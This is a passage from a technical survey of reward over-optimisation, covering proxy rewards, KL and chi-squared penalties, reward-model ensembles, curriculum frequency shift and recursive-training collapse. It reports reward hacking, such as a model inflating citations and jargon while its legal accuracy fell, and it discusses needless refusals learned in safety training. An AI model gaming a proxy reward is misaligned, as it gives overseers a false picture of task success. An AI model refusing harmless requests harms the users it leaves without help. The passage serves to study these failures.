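The number of comparisons also limits the gain. With M comparisons, of which a share p bears on any one task, the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), however the comparisons are used. The KL budget should therefore grow only as fast as log(pM), because the comparisons contain no information to guide optimisation beyond that point. In the experiments, the peak gold score closely followed √(log M), which rises by only 40 per cent when M goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, but the results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M.

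In both studies the proxy is trained to predict the gold score, so optimising it should improve the gold score somewhat at first. A hand-written proxy may produce no such improvement. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words. The proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward (1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none) stayed near zero throughout.

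Accuracy fell from 50 to 7.2 per cent on 320 test questions because the share of responses with a readable answer fell from 90 to 10.9 per cent. The true reward gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a response with no readable answer. Its average fell only from 0.10 to 0.035 because the share of wrong answers also fell, from 40 to 3.7 per cent. Scoring a missing answer as neutral makes the reward a poor measure of the target if people need answers.

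The model had not necessarily become worse at law. Longer responses scored higher, and responses grew until they reached the 256-token limit, which cut off the answer line at the end. Sahoo and Shenk note that the model may also have learned to avoid answering, and that a test with a higher limit could distinguish the two explanations. The model was right on 65.7 per cent of the roughly 35 questions it still answered, but on a smaller test set it answered five and got one right.

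### Why the shape of the error matters

Whether the target rises, levels off or falls depends on the errors that the search finds. Write the reward for one answer as r = u + e, where u is the correct judgement and e is the grader's error. Suppose u and e are independent and normal, with mean 0 and equal variance. An answer with r = 4 then has an expected true score of 2, because nothing distinguishes the two parts and on average each supplies half of the total. For unequal variances, Gao and colleagues give

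expected u given r = r × Var(u)/(Var(u) + Var(e))

If the error is independent and normal, with three times the target's variance, a proxy score of 4 means an expected true score of 1. The same arithmetic applies to scores that are high partly through luck on a small test. With this kind of error, selecting for a higher proxy score always raises the expected true score, but by less than the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues saw their gold scores fall, so they conclude that something other than independent normal error must have been involved.

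The argument from symmetry works for any distribution that u and e share, provided its average exists. So errors cause a problem when very large ones are more common than very good answers, not simply because they are large.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves what happens in several such cases. Suppose the true score u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the proxy score r is u plus an error that has an exponential distribution, with density e⁻ˣ for positive x. Once r exceeds 1, the relative probability of each value of u is the density of the error r − u, which is e⁻⁽ʳ⁻ᵘ⁾ = e⁻ʳeᵘ. The factor e⁻ʳ is the same for every u, so it cancels, and the expected true score is about 0.58 whether r is 2 or 200. Selecting for a higher r therefore raises the expected true score only until r reaches 1.

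Now let the error follow a power law, with density proportional to x⁻³·⁵ above some small minimum. This tail is much heavier, so extreme values are less rare. The relative probability of u is (r − u)⁻³·⁵. At r = 1.1 the expected true score is 0.94, because small errors are far more likely than large ones and most of the total probably comes from u. The expected true score falls to 0.69 at r = 2 and 0.53 at r = 10. An error of 9 is only slightly more likely than an error of 10, so a score of 10 gives almost no information about u. As r grows, the expected true score falls back to 0.5, the average without any selection.

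El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the proxy is useless, from a *strong* one, under which it is harmful. They define the two by the correlation between proxy and target among the options with the highest proxy scores. As this group shrinks, the correlation goes to zero under the weak law and becomes negative under the strong one. They proved the weak law for exponential error and the strong law for power-law error, both with a bounded target. Normal error counts as a very weak case, in which the correlation goes slowly to zero although the expected true score keeps rising.

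As a rough rule for power-law errors, if proxy and target have an overall correlation of 0.99, selection should be no stricter than the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent, roughly what best-of-100 does, would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Light tails are no guarantee if the error depends on the target. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a target with a standard normal distribution and a grader that is exactly right about unusual answers but makes normal errors, of variance 4, on those with true scores between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet nearly all very high scores belong to ordinary answers with lucky errors, so the expected true score stays bounded however high the proxy goes. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. It should be 1, since answers near the top of the range need less luck.)

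They suspect that this general kind of dependence explains the falling curves of 2022, because the reward models in their own study appeared light-tailed. Gao and colleagues give an example of how it could arise. If longer answers were better in all the training comparisons, a reward model may learn that length is always good, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anyone wants.

### The geometry of rise and fall

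Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the same pattern without assuming anything about how errors are distributed. Like Skalse and colleagues, they describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes both rewards linear. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward has one direction in which it rises fastest.

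Training on the proxy roughly follows the steepest path. Inside the solid, that path runs in the proxy's direction, and the target also rises if the angle between the two directions is below 90 degrees. Eventually the path meets a face and has to slide along it, following the part of the proxy's direction that lies within the face. That part can point away from the target.

For example, suppose a model can check its calculations once per answer and add up to three needless citations. A check adds 1 to both the proxy and the target, while each citation adds 1 to the proxy but subtracts 0.2 from the target. Starting from neither behaviour, training increases both equally until the model always checks and adds one citation, which brings the proxy to 2 and the target to 0.8. Checking cannot increase further, so the remaining proxy gain comes entirely from citations, which raise the proxy to 4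 and lower the target to 0.4.

This picture yields a stopping rule. Let φ be the angle between the current direction of travel and the proxy's direction, and suppose the target's direction is within θ of the proxy's. The angle between travel and target is then at most φ + θ, so the target cannot fall while φ + θ is below 90 degrees. In terms of the proxy alone, training should stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × (length of the proxy's gradient)

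In the example, θ is 56 degrees and the proxy's gradient has length 1.41, so the threshold is 1.18. The proxy reward rises by 1.41 per unit of distance on the first stretch but only by 1 on the second, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops training at the corner.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule prevents any fall in the true reward along the path, provided that the true angle is no larger than θ. If the proxy gain per unit of distance also declines steadily, as it does on the steepest path, the stopping point is the best on that path for the worst target within the angle. But for most other targets within the angle, continuing would have helped. In their experiments, stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

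They also tested how often this fall happens, using small grid worlds and randomly generated decision problems. The target rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of runs. These environments are far simpler than language, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the fall happens there, but it shows that an imperfect proxy doesn't always lead to one.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, that the strong regime is plausibly the default, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimisation. Their first point is persuasive where nobody can measure the true goal. But where some true evaluations are available, as with mathematics problems that have known answers, people can estimate the angle between the proxy and the true reward, or watch for the true reward to fall. The second point depends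 on tails and dependencies that few people have measured.

### Penalties for moving away from the original model

The standard precaution is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Training then maximises

S − λ KL(π ‖ π₀)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that the grader is most reliable on answers like those the original model writes. The best policy for this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

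*GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, points out that if two outputs are equally likely under the original model, their relative probability in the ideal solution depends only on their proxy scores. With λ = 0.5 and proxy scores of 3 and 2, the first becomes e², or 7.4, times as likely as the second, even if it is the worse one. When the reward is only 0 or 1, accepted answers keep their original proportions. Suppose a model writes correct answers 20 per cent of the time and wrong answers that pass the check 1 per cent of the time. In the ideal solution, wrong answers remain one in 21 of those that pass, however small λ is. Real training changes the probabilities of many answers at once and may not preserve this proportion.

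Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At a given KL, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Sahoo and Shenk used a KL penalty with weight 0.02 throughout, and accuracy still collapsed.

Kwa and colleagues proved that heavy-tailed error can defeat the KL penalty completely. Suppose the chance of an error above x is x⁻³. One answer in 10¹² then has an error above 10,000, and those errors average 15,000. A policy that produces such answers one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average proxy score by about 15. Its KL divergence is only about 0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²), or 0.02 nats. Making the answers rarer and their errors larger can bring the divergence arbitrarily close to zero for the same proxy gain, with no gain on the target.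 With standard normal error, the inequality from Aouad and colleagues shows that raising the average error by 15 takes more than 110 nats.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found approximately normal scores. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the best one in 1 per cent of answers would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the reward by only about 0.02. They did not search every sequence, and future rewards may behave differently. A bounded reward rules out this failure, but a bound can do harm when the true stakes are unbounded. For example, a trading agent whose reward stops falling beyond a certain loss would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

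The chi-squared divergence penalises rare answers much more heavily than KL does, because it averages π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over answers drawn from π, while KL averages the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y). For the policy that produces one-in-10¹² answers a thousandth of the time, the chi-squared divergence is about a million. For best-of-64 it is 31, compared with a KL of 3.2.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) showed that this divergence leads to a guarantee. The only condition is the positive correlation mentioned earlier (here ρ) between proxy and true reward on the original policy's behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a traffic simulator, average speed correlates with short commutes under ordinary driving. Optimising average speed led automated cars to block a motorway ramp, which kept motorway traffic fast but left the cars behind them waiting indefinitely.

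To see where the guarantee comes from, measure both rewards in standard deviations from their original averages. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1. A new policy can shift the average of that remainder by at most √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. Therefore

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)]/ρ

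With a correlation of 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but a proxy gain below 0.6 does not guarantee any true gain.

The chi-squared penalty's measured advantage over the KL penalty is modest for language models. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The original policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. Training with the KL penalty gave 16.81, and with the chi-squared penalty 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Both results also use the best weight for each penalty, which could not be identified without access to the true reward.

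What the penalty compares matters more in tasks with many steps. One of their environments simulates a diabetic patient, with a proxy that prioritises the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changes any single action, but it gradually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the choice of action failed to improve on the original policy, whereas penalising changes in how often each situation and action occurred achieved most of the improvement gained by training on the true reward.

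Other work also tries to replace plain KL. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) found that when heavy-tailed proxies were optimised under KL control, the gold reward rose and then fell as the proxy reward grew. Rényi penalties, which weight large probability ratios more heavily, kept the two rewards closer together. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead penalises reward that comes from features unusual in the original model's answers, where the reward model has little evidence.

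### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble is meant to reduce the error in the reward itself. Developers train several reward models and score each answer by the models' average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. An answer that exploits one model's mistake then gains little unless the others make the same mistake.

The benefit depends on how much error the models share. In the earlier normal case, a proxy score of 4 meant an expected true score of 2. If the errors of five models were independent, averaging would cut the error variance from 1 to 0.2, and a score of 4 would mean 3.3. If half of the variance is common to all the models, averaging cuts it only to 0.6, and a score of 4 means 2.5. Even an unlimited number of models would raise this only to 2.7. Models trained on the same comparisons may well share errors, and a mistake they all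 make won't show up as disagreement between them.

Aouad and colleagues cite ensembles as a way to reduce over-optimisation. One of the studies they cite, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), concludes in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) notes that ensembles and related methods choose which answers to label according to the model's uncertainty. It proposes instead choosing answers to limit the worst case over a class of possible true rewards, which could also cover errors that the models share.

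Fresh labels can correct shared errors too. Gao and colleagues calculated, but did not test, the effect of retraining the proxy on the latest policy's answers k times during a run. If α and β stayed the same, the final gold score would rise by βd log k, so going from one round to two would add as much as going from ten to twenty. Wang and colleagues warn that learners and graders that adapt to each other often come to share blind spots, in which case further rounds would add less than the formula gives.

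## Curricula that change how often situations occur

A curriculum can make a learner worse at the real tasks even when every practice task is realistic and every reward is correct. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of a self-driving car that trains in a simulator. Icy roads are rare but difficult, so a curriculum that favours instructive situations will include many of them. The car usually cannot detect ice in advance, so it may learn to drive as if ice were common, and go too slowly in fair weather. Jiang and colleagues call this problem *curriculum-induced covariate shift*. (Covariate shift is the standard term for a difference between the inputs a model meets in training and those it meets in use.)

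The example belongs to *environment design*, which Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) introduced. Developers supply a simulator with adjustable settings, such as the positions of walls, and an algorithm chooses the settings for each practice level. Many such algorithms favour levels on which the learner has high *regret*:

regret = best achievable reward on the level − learner's reward on the level

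Regret is zero both for levels the learner has mastered and for impossible ones. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret requires knowing the best policy, so practical methods use rough estimates. These estimates have their own flaws, and even exact regret doesn't account for how often a level occurs in reality.

### When frequencies change the best policy

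Let z be the part of a situation that the curriculum controls, such as where the ice lies, and let o be everything the learner has observed so far. The value of a policy π from this point on is

V(π | o) = Σ P(z | o) V(π | o, z), with P(z | o) proportional to P(z) × Pr(o | z)

Here P(z) is the real frequency of z, and V(π | o, z) is the average reward still to come if the situation is z. Training on a curriculum replaces P(z) with the curriculum's frequency Q(z) and changes nothing else in the formula.

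If only one situation is compatible with what the learner has observed, its probability given o is 1 under both P and Q, so each policy's value is the same under both. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a shift in frequencies can change the best policy only where something the learner cannot observe still matters. They call such unknowns *aleatoric*.

The argument also requires the curriculum to cover every real situation, meaning that Q(z) is above zero wherever P(z) is. If icy roads never appear in training, the car has no chance to learn to drive on them, even if it can see the ice perfectly.

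The condition concerns the best possible policy, which training may not reach. In the earlier example, practising on nine algebra problems for every geometry problem lowered the learner's real score, even though the learner could tell the two apart by reading the question. With enough capacity and practice, it would learn to solve both kinds under either mix. More practice does not help with hidden ice, because training approaches the wrong policy. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) studies the separate question of whether a learner can keep adapting while its training levels change.

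### Apples and bananas

Jiang and colleagues built a small game to isolate the effect. The learner crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and eats either an apple or a banana in the last one. Only one fruit is correct on each level, and the learner cannot observe which. A correct apple gives a reward of 3, a correct banana gives 10, and the wrong fruit gives nothing. In reality, the apple is correct on 70 per cent of levels. Always eating the apple therefore earns an average of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, and always eating the banana earns an average of 0.3 × 10 = 3.0.

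If the apple is correct on a share q of the practice levels, the apple policy earns 3q in practice and the banana policy earns 10(1 − q). The apple is the better choice when q exceeds 10/13, or about 77 per cent. At 80 per cent, apples earn 2.4 and bananas 2.0, so a learner that switches from bananas to apples gains 0.4 on the proxy and loses 0.9 on the target. A total variation distance of only 0.1 between real and practice levels is enough to cause this loss. A shift twice as large in the other direction, to 50 per cent, would do no harm because the banana would remain the better choice.

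Now suppose a sign in the last room names the correct fruit. The best policy is then to follow the sign, whatever the share of apple levels. But if the curriculum contains no banana levels, the learner never finds out what to do when the sign reads "banana".

Choosing levels by regret makes the shares of apple and banana levels unstable. A learner that always eats bananas has a regret of 3 on apple levels and 0 on banana levels, so the curriculum fills up with apple levels. Once the learner switches to apples, its regret is 10 on banana levels, and the curriculum fills up with those instead. At the only equilibrium, apples are correct on 10/13 of levels and the learner eats apples 3/13 of the time. Its regret is then 2.3 on both kinds of level, the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve. But on the real levels this learner would earn about 2.8, less than the 3.0 it would get from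 always eating bananas.

Low regret everywhere is still a common goal in environment design. In *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Chen (2026) want a policy that "performs optimally across all environments". No such policy exists in the fruit game, because the best choice on an apple level is the worst on a banana level.

In the experiment, Jiang and colleagues used Robust Prioritized Level Replay, which stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them. The share of apple levels swung widely, and after 200 million steps the learner still did not reliably choose bananas. It scored lower than a learner trained on random levels, which got a mean reward of only about 1.0 because it struggled to get through the rooms without a curriculum. The best results came from fixing the share of apple levels at the real 70 per cent and letting the curriculum choose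 only the rooms. The uncorrected curriculum did less harm when the real share was 50 or 30 per cent, further from the threshold.

### Fixing or reweighting the frequencies

Jiang and colleagues call this remedy *naive grounding*. It draws the hidden variable at its real frequency and lets the curriculum control everything else. This has no drawback in the fruit game, where the correct fruit affects only the final reward. In the driving example, however, it removes the extra practice on ice that the curriculum was meant to provide. Each track in their driving simulator has its own rate of ice, drawn from a Beta(1, 15) distribution, which averages one icy tile in 16. The chance that a track's rate exceeds 40 per cent is 0.6¹⁵, or about one in 2,100, so a car that trains at the real frequencies will almost never practise on such a track.

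*Importance weighting* lets the curriculum choose freely and corrects for its choices afterwards. It multiplies each episode's contribution to the gradient step by

w(z) = P(z)/Q(z)

The curriculum's frequencies then cancel:

Σ Q(z) × [P(z)/Q(z)] × r(z) = Σ P(z) r(z)

where r(z) is the average reward in situation z. If the apple is correct on 90 per cent of practice levels, apple levels get a weight of 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 and banana levels 0.3/0.1 = 3. The weighted averages are 2.1 for eating apples and 3.0 for eating bananas, just as in reality.

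Weighting episodes can increase variance. As a rule of thumb, n weighted episodes are as informative as n divided by the average of w² unweighted ones. That average is 1.44 in this example, so 100 weighted episodes are as informative as about 69 unweighted ones. The loss is much larger when a level has many independent hidden variables, because their weights multiply. Suppose each tile is icy 5 per cent of the time in reality and 40 per cent of the time in the curriculum. An icy tile then has a weight of 0.125 and a dry one 1.58, and the average of w² is 1.51 per tile. Over 20 tiles the average is 1.51²⁰, or about 3,800, so it takes roughly 3,800 weighted episodes to match one unweighted episode.

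Even with unlimited data, importance weighting would undo much of the curriculum's purpose. Icy episodes occur more often but each counts for proportionally less, so the average gradient step for a given policy is the same as without a curriculum. The curriculum then only makes estimates of what happens in rare situations more precise, which is useful when those situations strongly affect the average reward. An earlier method, OFFER, used importance weighting this way. As Jiang and colleagues point out, it aimed for a high average reward in one environment, not competence in all of them.

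Language-model training uses similar weights to correct another mismatch between the model being trained and the copy that generates its practice answers. Correct weights average 1 over many samples, so their average is a simple check. *Advantage Matching* (2026) reports that the average weight for whole answers differed from 1, a sign of bias in the sampling.

### Redrawing what the learner cannot see

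Jiang and colleagues' own remedy, SAMPLR (short for Sample-Matched Prioritized Level Replay), corrects each step of an episode separately. On an icy track it works as follows:

1. The curriculum selects a track with high estimated regret, and the car starts driving on it.
2. At each step, the algorithm calculates how likely different amounts of ice ahead would be in reality, given the tiles the car has already crossed. The Beta(1, 15) distribution becomes Beta(1 + icy tiles crossed, 15 + dry tiles crossed).
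3. The algorithm copies the car's exact physical state into a second simulator and redraws the ice on all unvisited tiles from this updated distribution.
4. The car's next action takes effect in the second simulator, and the learner trains on the reward and next state that result.
5. The first simulator continues along the original track, and the process repeats from step 2.

If 8 of the first 20 tiles were icy, the updated distribution is Beta(9, 27), and the redrawn tiles are icy 25 per cent of the time on average. If all 20 were dry, it is Beta(1, 35), and the average is 2.8 per cent. The car can therefore practise on roads where it has already met ice much more often than it would in reality, while the redrawn tiles are still icy as often as they really would be after such a start.

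Because a policy can respond differently to each history of observations, the best policy for this kind of training is also the best in reality after every history that the training covers. Jiang and colleagues also prove a stronger result for when the curriculum and learner reach equilibrium. If the policy is then within ε of the best possible on the levels with the highest regret, it is within ε on every level, including rare ones. Training at the real frequencies guarantees this only on average. A policy within 0.01 of the best on average could still lose 10 points on levels that occur one time in a thousand. Real training may not reach an equilibrium, as the swings in the fruit game showed.

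### Driving on black ice

To test SAMPLR, Jiang and colleagues trained cars for 5 million steps in a racing simulator. The car receives an overhead picture of the road that doesn't show ice, and it cannot brake or accelerate on an icy tile. A full lap earns 1,000 points, minus 0.1 for each time step. They then tested the cars on Formula 1 tracks, which were longer and more complex than the training tracks. The table shows mean scores over ten runs, with standard errors.

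| Ice on the test tracks | Random levels | Uncorrected curriculum | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real frequencies | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20 per cent | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40 per cent | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60 per cent | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80 per cent | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

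At the real frequencies, both corrections beat the uncorrected curriculum by about 75 points, more than three times the standard error of the difference, and score about the same as each other. SAMPLR does better than naive grounding on icier tracks, with a lead of 120 points, or about three standard errors, at 40 per cent ice. Jiang and colleagues report p < 0.001 for this result, which is stronger than the standard errors suggest. With 60 per cent ice or more, no method trains an agent to drive well.

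The uncorrected curriculum gave the car ice less often than it really occurs, probably because dry tracks bring higher rewards and the regret estimate grows with reward. As a result, the car had too little practice on ice. This differs from the failure in the opening example, so the experiment does not show that a curriculum with too much ice makes a car overcautious.

SAMPLR requires the real frequencies of the hidden variables and a simulator that can return to an exact state. Such a simulator is easy to provide in most reinforcement learning, which takes place in simulation anyway. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, argues that the method could therefore work with nearly all automatic curricula. The real frequencies are often harder to obtain. The black-ice experiment used the exact distribution of ice and a perfect copy of the simulator, so it does not show how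 well the method would work with estimates of either. Training also took 42 hours, compared with 24 for the other methods. Jiang and colleagues warn that if the estimated frequencies are biased, for instance about the demographics of users, the resulting policy may be biased in the same way.

### When the real frequencies are unknown

A sample of real tasks can be used in place of known frequencies. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) uses mazes in which green moss tends to grow near the goal and lava tends to lie far from it. The learner sees only the adjacent squares, so it should head towards moss. If a generator places moss and lava at random, moss no longer indicates where the goal is, and the learner gains nothing by following it.

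Garcin and colleagues fitted a generative model to 512 real mazes, produced new mazes by blending pairs of them, and increased the share of new mazes during training. On 2,048 held-out real mazes, the learner earned 1.2 times as much reward as with the next best method. Learners trained on mazes from unconstrained generators did poorly on both the held-out mazes and the original 512. Starting a generator from the real mazes did not prevent this, because its repeated edits soon produced mazes unlike them.

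They also propose measuring the *shift gap*, the learner's average score on the curriculum's mix minus its average on the original training levels, all weighted equally. In the earlier example, where the score rose 18 points only because the curriculum moved towards easy tasks, the shift gap is the full 18 points. The measure requires no held-out tasks, but it can understate the harm. In the fruit game, suppose a learner eats apples because they are correct on 80 per cent of practice levels. It scores 2.4 in practice and 2.1 in reality, so the shift gap is only 0.3, although the learner earns 0.9 less than the best policy would.

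A curriculum can do harm by breaking the link between a hidden variable and its visible signs, even if the variable has the right frequency. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) demonstrate this with a box-pushing game in *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning*. A hidden variable determines both the colour of the box and the reward for pushing it to the goal. A yellow box earns 10 points and a blue one loses 10, and the box is blue three times out of four. Suppose a curriculum makes every box yellow without changing the hidden variable. Pushing a yellow box then earns 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5 on average, so the learner learns never to push. When Li and colleagues let four existing curriculum methods fix the colour, none of the learners learned to push the yellow box to the goal.

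Their test for a safe edit uses a diagram of cause and effect in the task and doesn't require knowing how often situations occur. A curriculum may change a feature if, given what the learner observes and does, the change provides no further information about later rewards. Changing the box's starting position passes the test, but changing its colour fails.

### Language models

A complete mathematics problem contains all the information that determines its answer, so changing how often such problems appear should not change the best policy. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that a curriculum can be very efficient in this case. They assume a reliable answer checker and a class of models that includes a perfectly accurate one, which is the best under every mix of problems.

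The algorithm requests worked solutions only for problems that the current models get wrong, trains a new model on them, and combines the models' answers. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent accuracy would normally take about ten times as many worked solutions. With the curriculum, the number grows only with the logarithm of 1/(error rate), so the same improvement takes about 50 per cent more. The theorem measures accuracy at the problems' original frequencies, so accuracy on the target improves too, as long as those frequencies match the target's.

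The effective frequencies of situations can change even without a deliberate curriculum. *CurveRL* (2026) proves that common algorithms such as GRPO weight problems by difficulty in a way that is equivalent to assuming a particular prior distribution. Drawing problems at their real frequencies therefore does not ensure that they influence training in those proportions.

Other language tasks do have hidden variables or gaps in coverage. For example, if every training question has an answer, declining to answer never earns a reward. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards made models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. A lack of such questions in training is a plausible cause, though the results do not isolate it. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), dedicated training on unanswerable questions helped a 3-billion-parameter model match or outperform much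 larger ones.

Safety training is a clearer case, because harmful and harmless requests often share wording. If only the harmful training examples contain that wording, a model can learn to refuse whenever it appears. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compared two sets of harmless training examples and found that 248 examples sharing wording with the harmful requests reduced needless refusals far more than about 22,000 general ones.

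Nobody appears to have applied SAMPLR to a language model. A natural use would be training an assistant with simulated users who leave some of their wishes unstated. A program could save the conversation at any point, resample the unstated wishes and continue. This would require data on how often real users who have said the same things want each possible outcome, and ordinary chat logs rarely record unstated wishes.

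## Repeated training on a model's own data

In all the failures described so far, either training raises a flawed reward or a curriculum favours some situations over others. Generated data can also drift away from the target without any optimisation or selection, because each model learns from a finite sample of its predecessor's output.

### Fitting a normal distribution again and again

Suppose the real data are n numbers from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Fit a normal distribution to them, draw n new numbers from the fit, fit again, and so on. The standard maximum-likelihood fit measures the variance around the sample's own mean x̄, and

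average of (x − x̄)² = average of (x − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)²

The first term on the right has an expected value of σ², and the second has an expected value of σ²/n because x̄ is an average of n independent numbers. The expected variance of the fit is therefore σ²(1 − 1/n), a downward bias that Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, call familiar. Every round multiplies by the same factor, so after k rounds

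expected variance = σ²(1 − 1/n)ᵏ

With 100 samples, about 37 per cent of the variance is left on average after 100 rounds. A typical run keeps only about 13 per cent, but a few runs with unusually large variances pull up the average.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at σ². But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and the product of such factors typically shrinks. For example, a fall of 50 per cent followed by a rise of 50 per cent leaves 75 per cent of the original variance.

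Rare cases disappear first. If the variance falls to 37 per cent and the mean does not change, values more than one original standard deviation from the mean become about three times rarer, and those more than three away become nearly 4,000 times rarer. This loss does not show up in the training score, because narrower data are easier to fit. The model's average log-probability rises by 0.50 on its own samples but falls by 0.36 on real data.

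Words behave in the same way. Suppose a model learns only how often each word occurs in a long text, then writes a new text of the same length at those frequencies. A word that occurred c times has about an e⁻ᶜ chance of being absent from the new text, which is 37 per cent for c = 1 and 0.005 per cent for c = 10. An absent word never returns. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) points out that this is the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model in genetics for variants that are neither useful nor harmful. A rare word's expected frequency never changes, but the rarest words are the most likely to disappear. After 100 rounds of training and writing, a word that originally occurred once survives in about 2 per cent of runs, and one that occurred 100 times survives in about 86 per cent.

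Neural networks do not copy their training data exactly. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) measured how far they depart from the Wright–Fisher process and found that its sequence-generating networks gave some probability to items they had never seen. The networks therefore lost variety more slowly than the process predicts, but spurious items also persisted.

### The 2024 experiment

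*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, made the problem famous. It distinguishes *early model collapse*, in which a model loses the rare cases, from *late model collapse*, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. The paper attributes collapse to finite samples, models that cannot represent the data exactly, and training procedures that do not find the best fit.

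Shumailov et al. fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the 64 tokens that followed each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next model. They repeated these steps for each generation and ran the whole experiment five times. By the ninth generation, a model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

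Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. For later rounds without real data, the paper reports a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This probably means that perplexity rose from 20 to 28, although the paper doesn't explain why this starts at 20 rather than the earlier 34. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read a graph in an earlier version of the paper as showing perplexity levelling off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. When each round included a random 10 per cent of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

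The experiment measures more than sampling error because Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Every round therefore favoured common phrasing. Penalising repetition did not help, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

### Adding data instead of replacing it

In the normal-distribution example and the worst case of the *Nature* experiment, each round discards all earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that training sets normally grow. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each round they sampled a new dataset of the same size and either replaced the old data or added to it. Replacing the data raised the error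 on held-out original stories in every configuration, while adding to it kept the error steady or lowered it.

Linear regression shows why. Suppose the real data are m examples in which the outcome depends on d input variables, plus noise of variance σ². Each fitted model then generates new outcomes for the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same size. The expected error of the first model, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

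E = σ²d/(m − d − 1)

If each batch replaces the last, every round adds another E, and the k-th model has an error of kE. If the batches accumulate, the i-th model's coefficients are the average of what i separate batches would give. The earlier batches average to the previous model's coefficients wᵢ₋₁, and the new batch gives wᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is the effect of its noise. Hence

wᵢ = [(i − 1)wᵢ₋₁ + wᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ]/i = wᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ/i

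The new noise has only 1/i of its usual effect, so it adds E/i² to the expected squared error. The total is

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) ≤ E × π²/6

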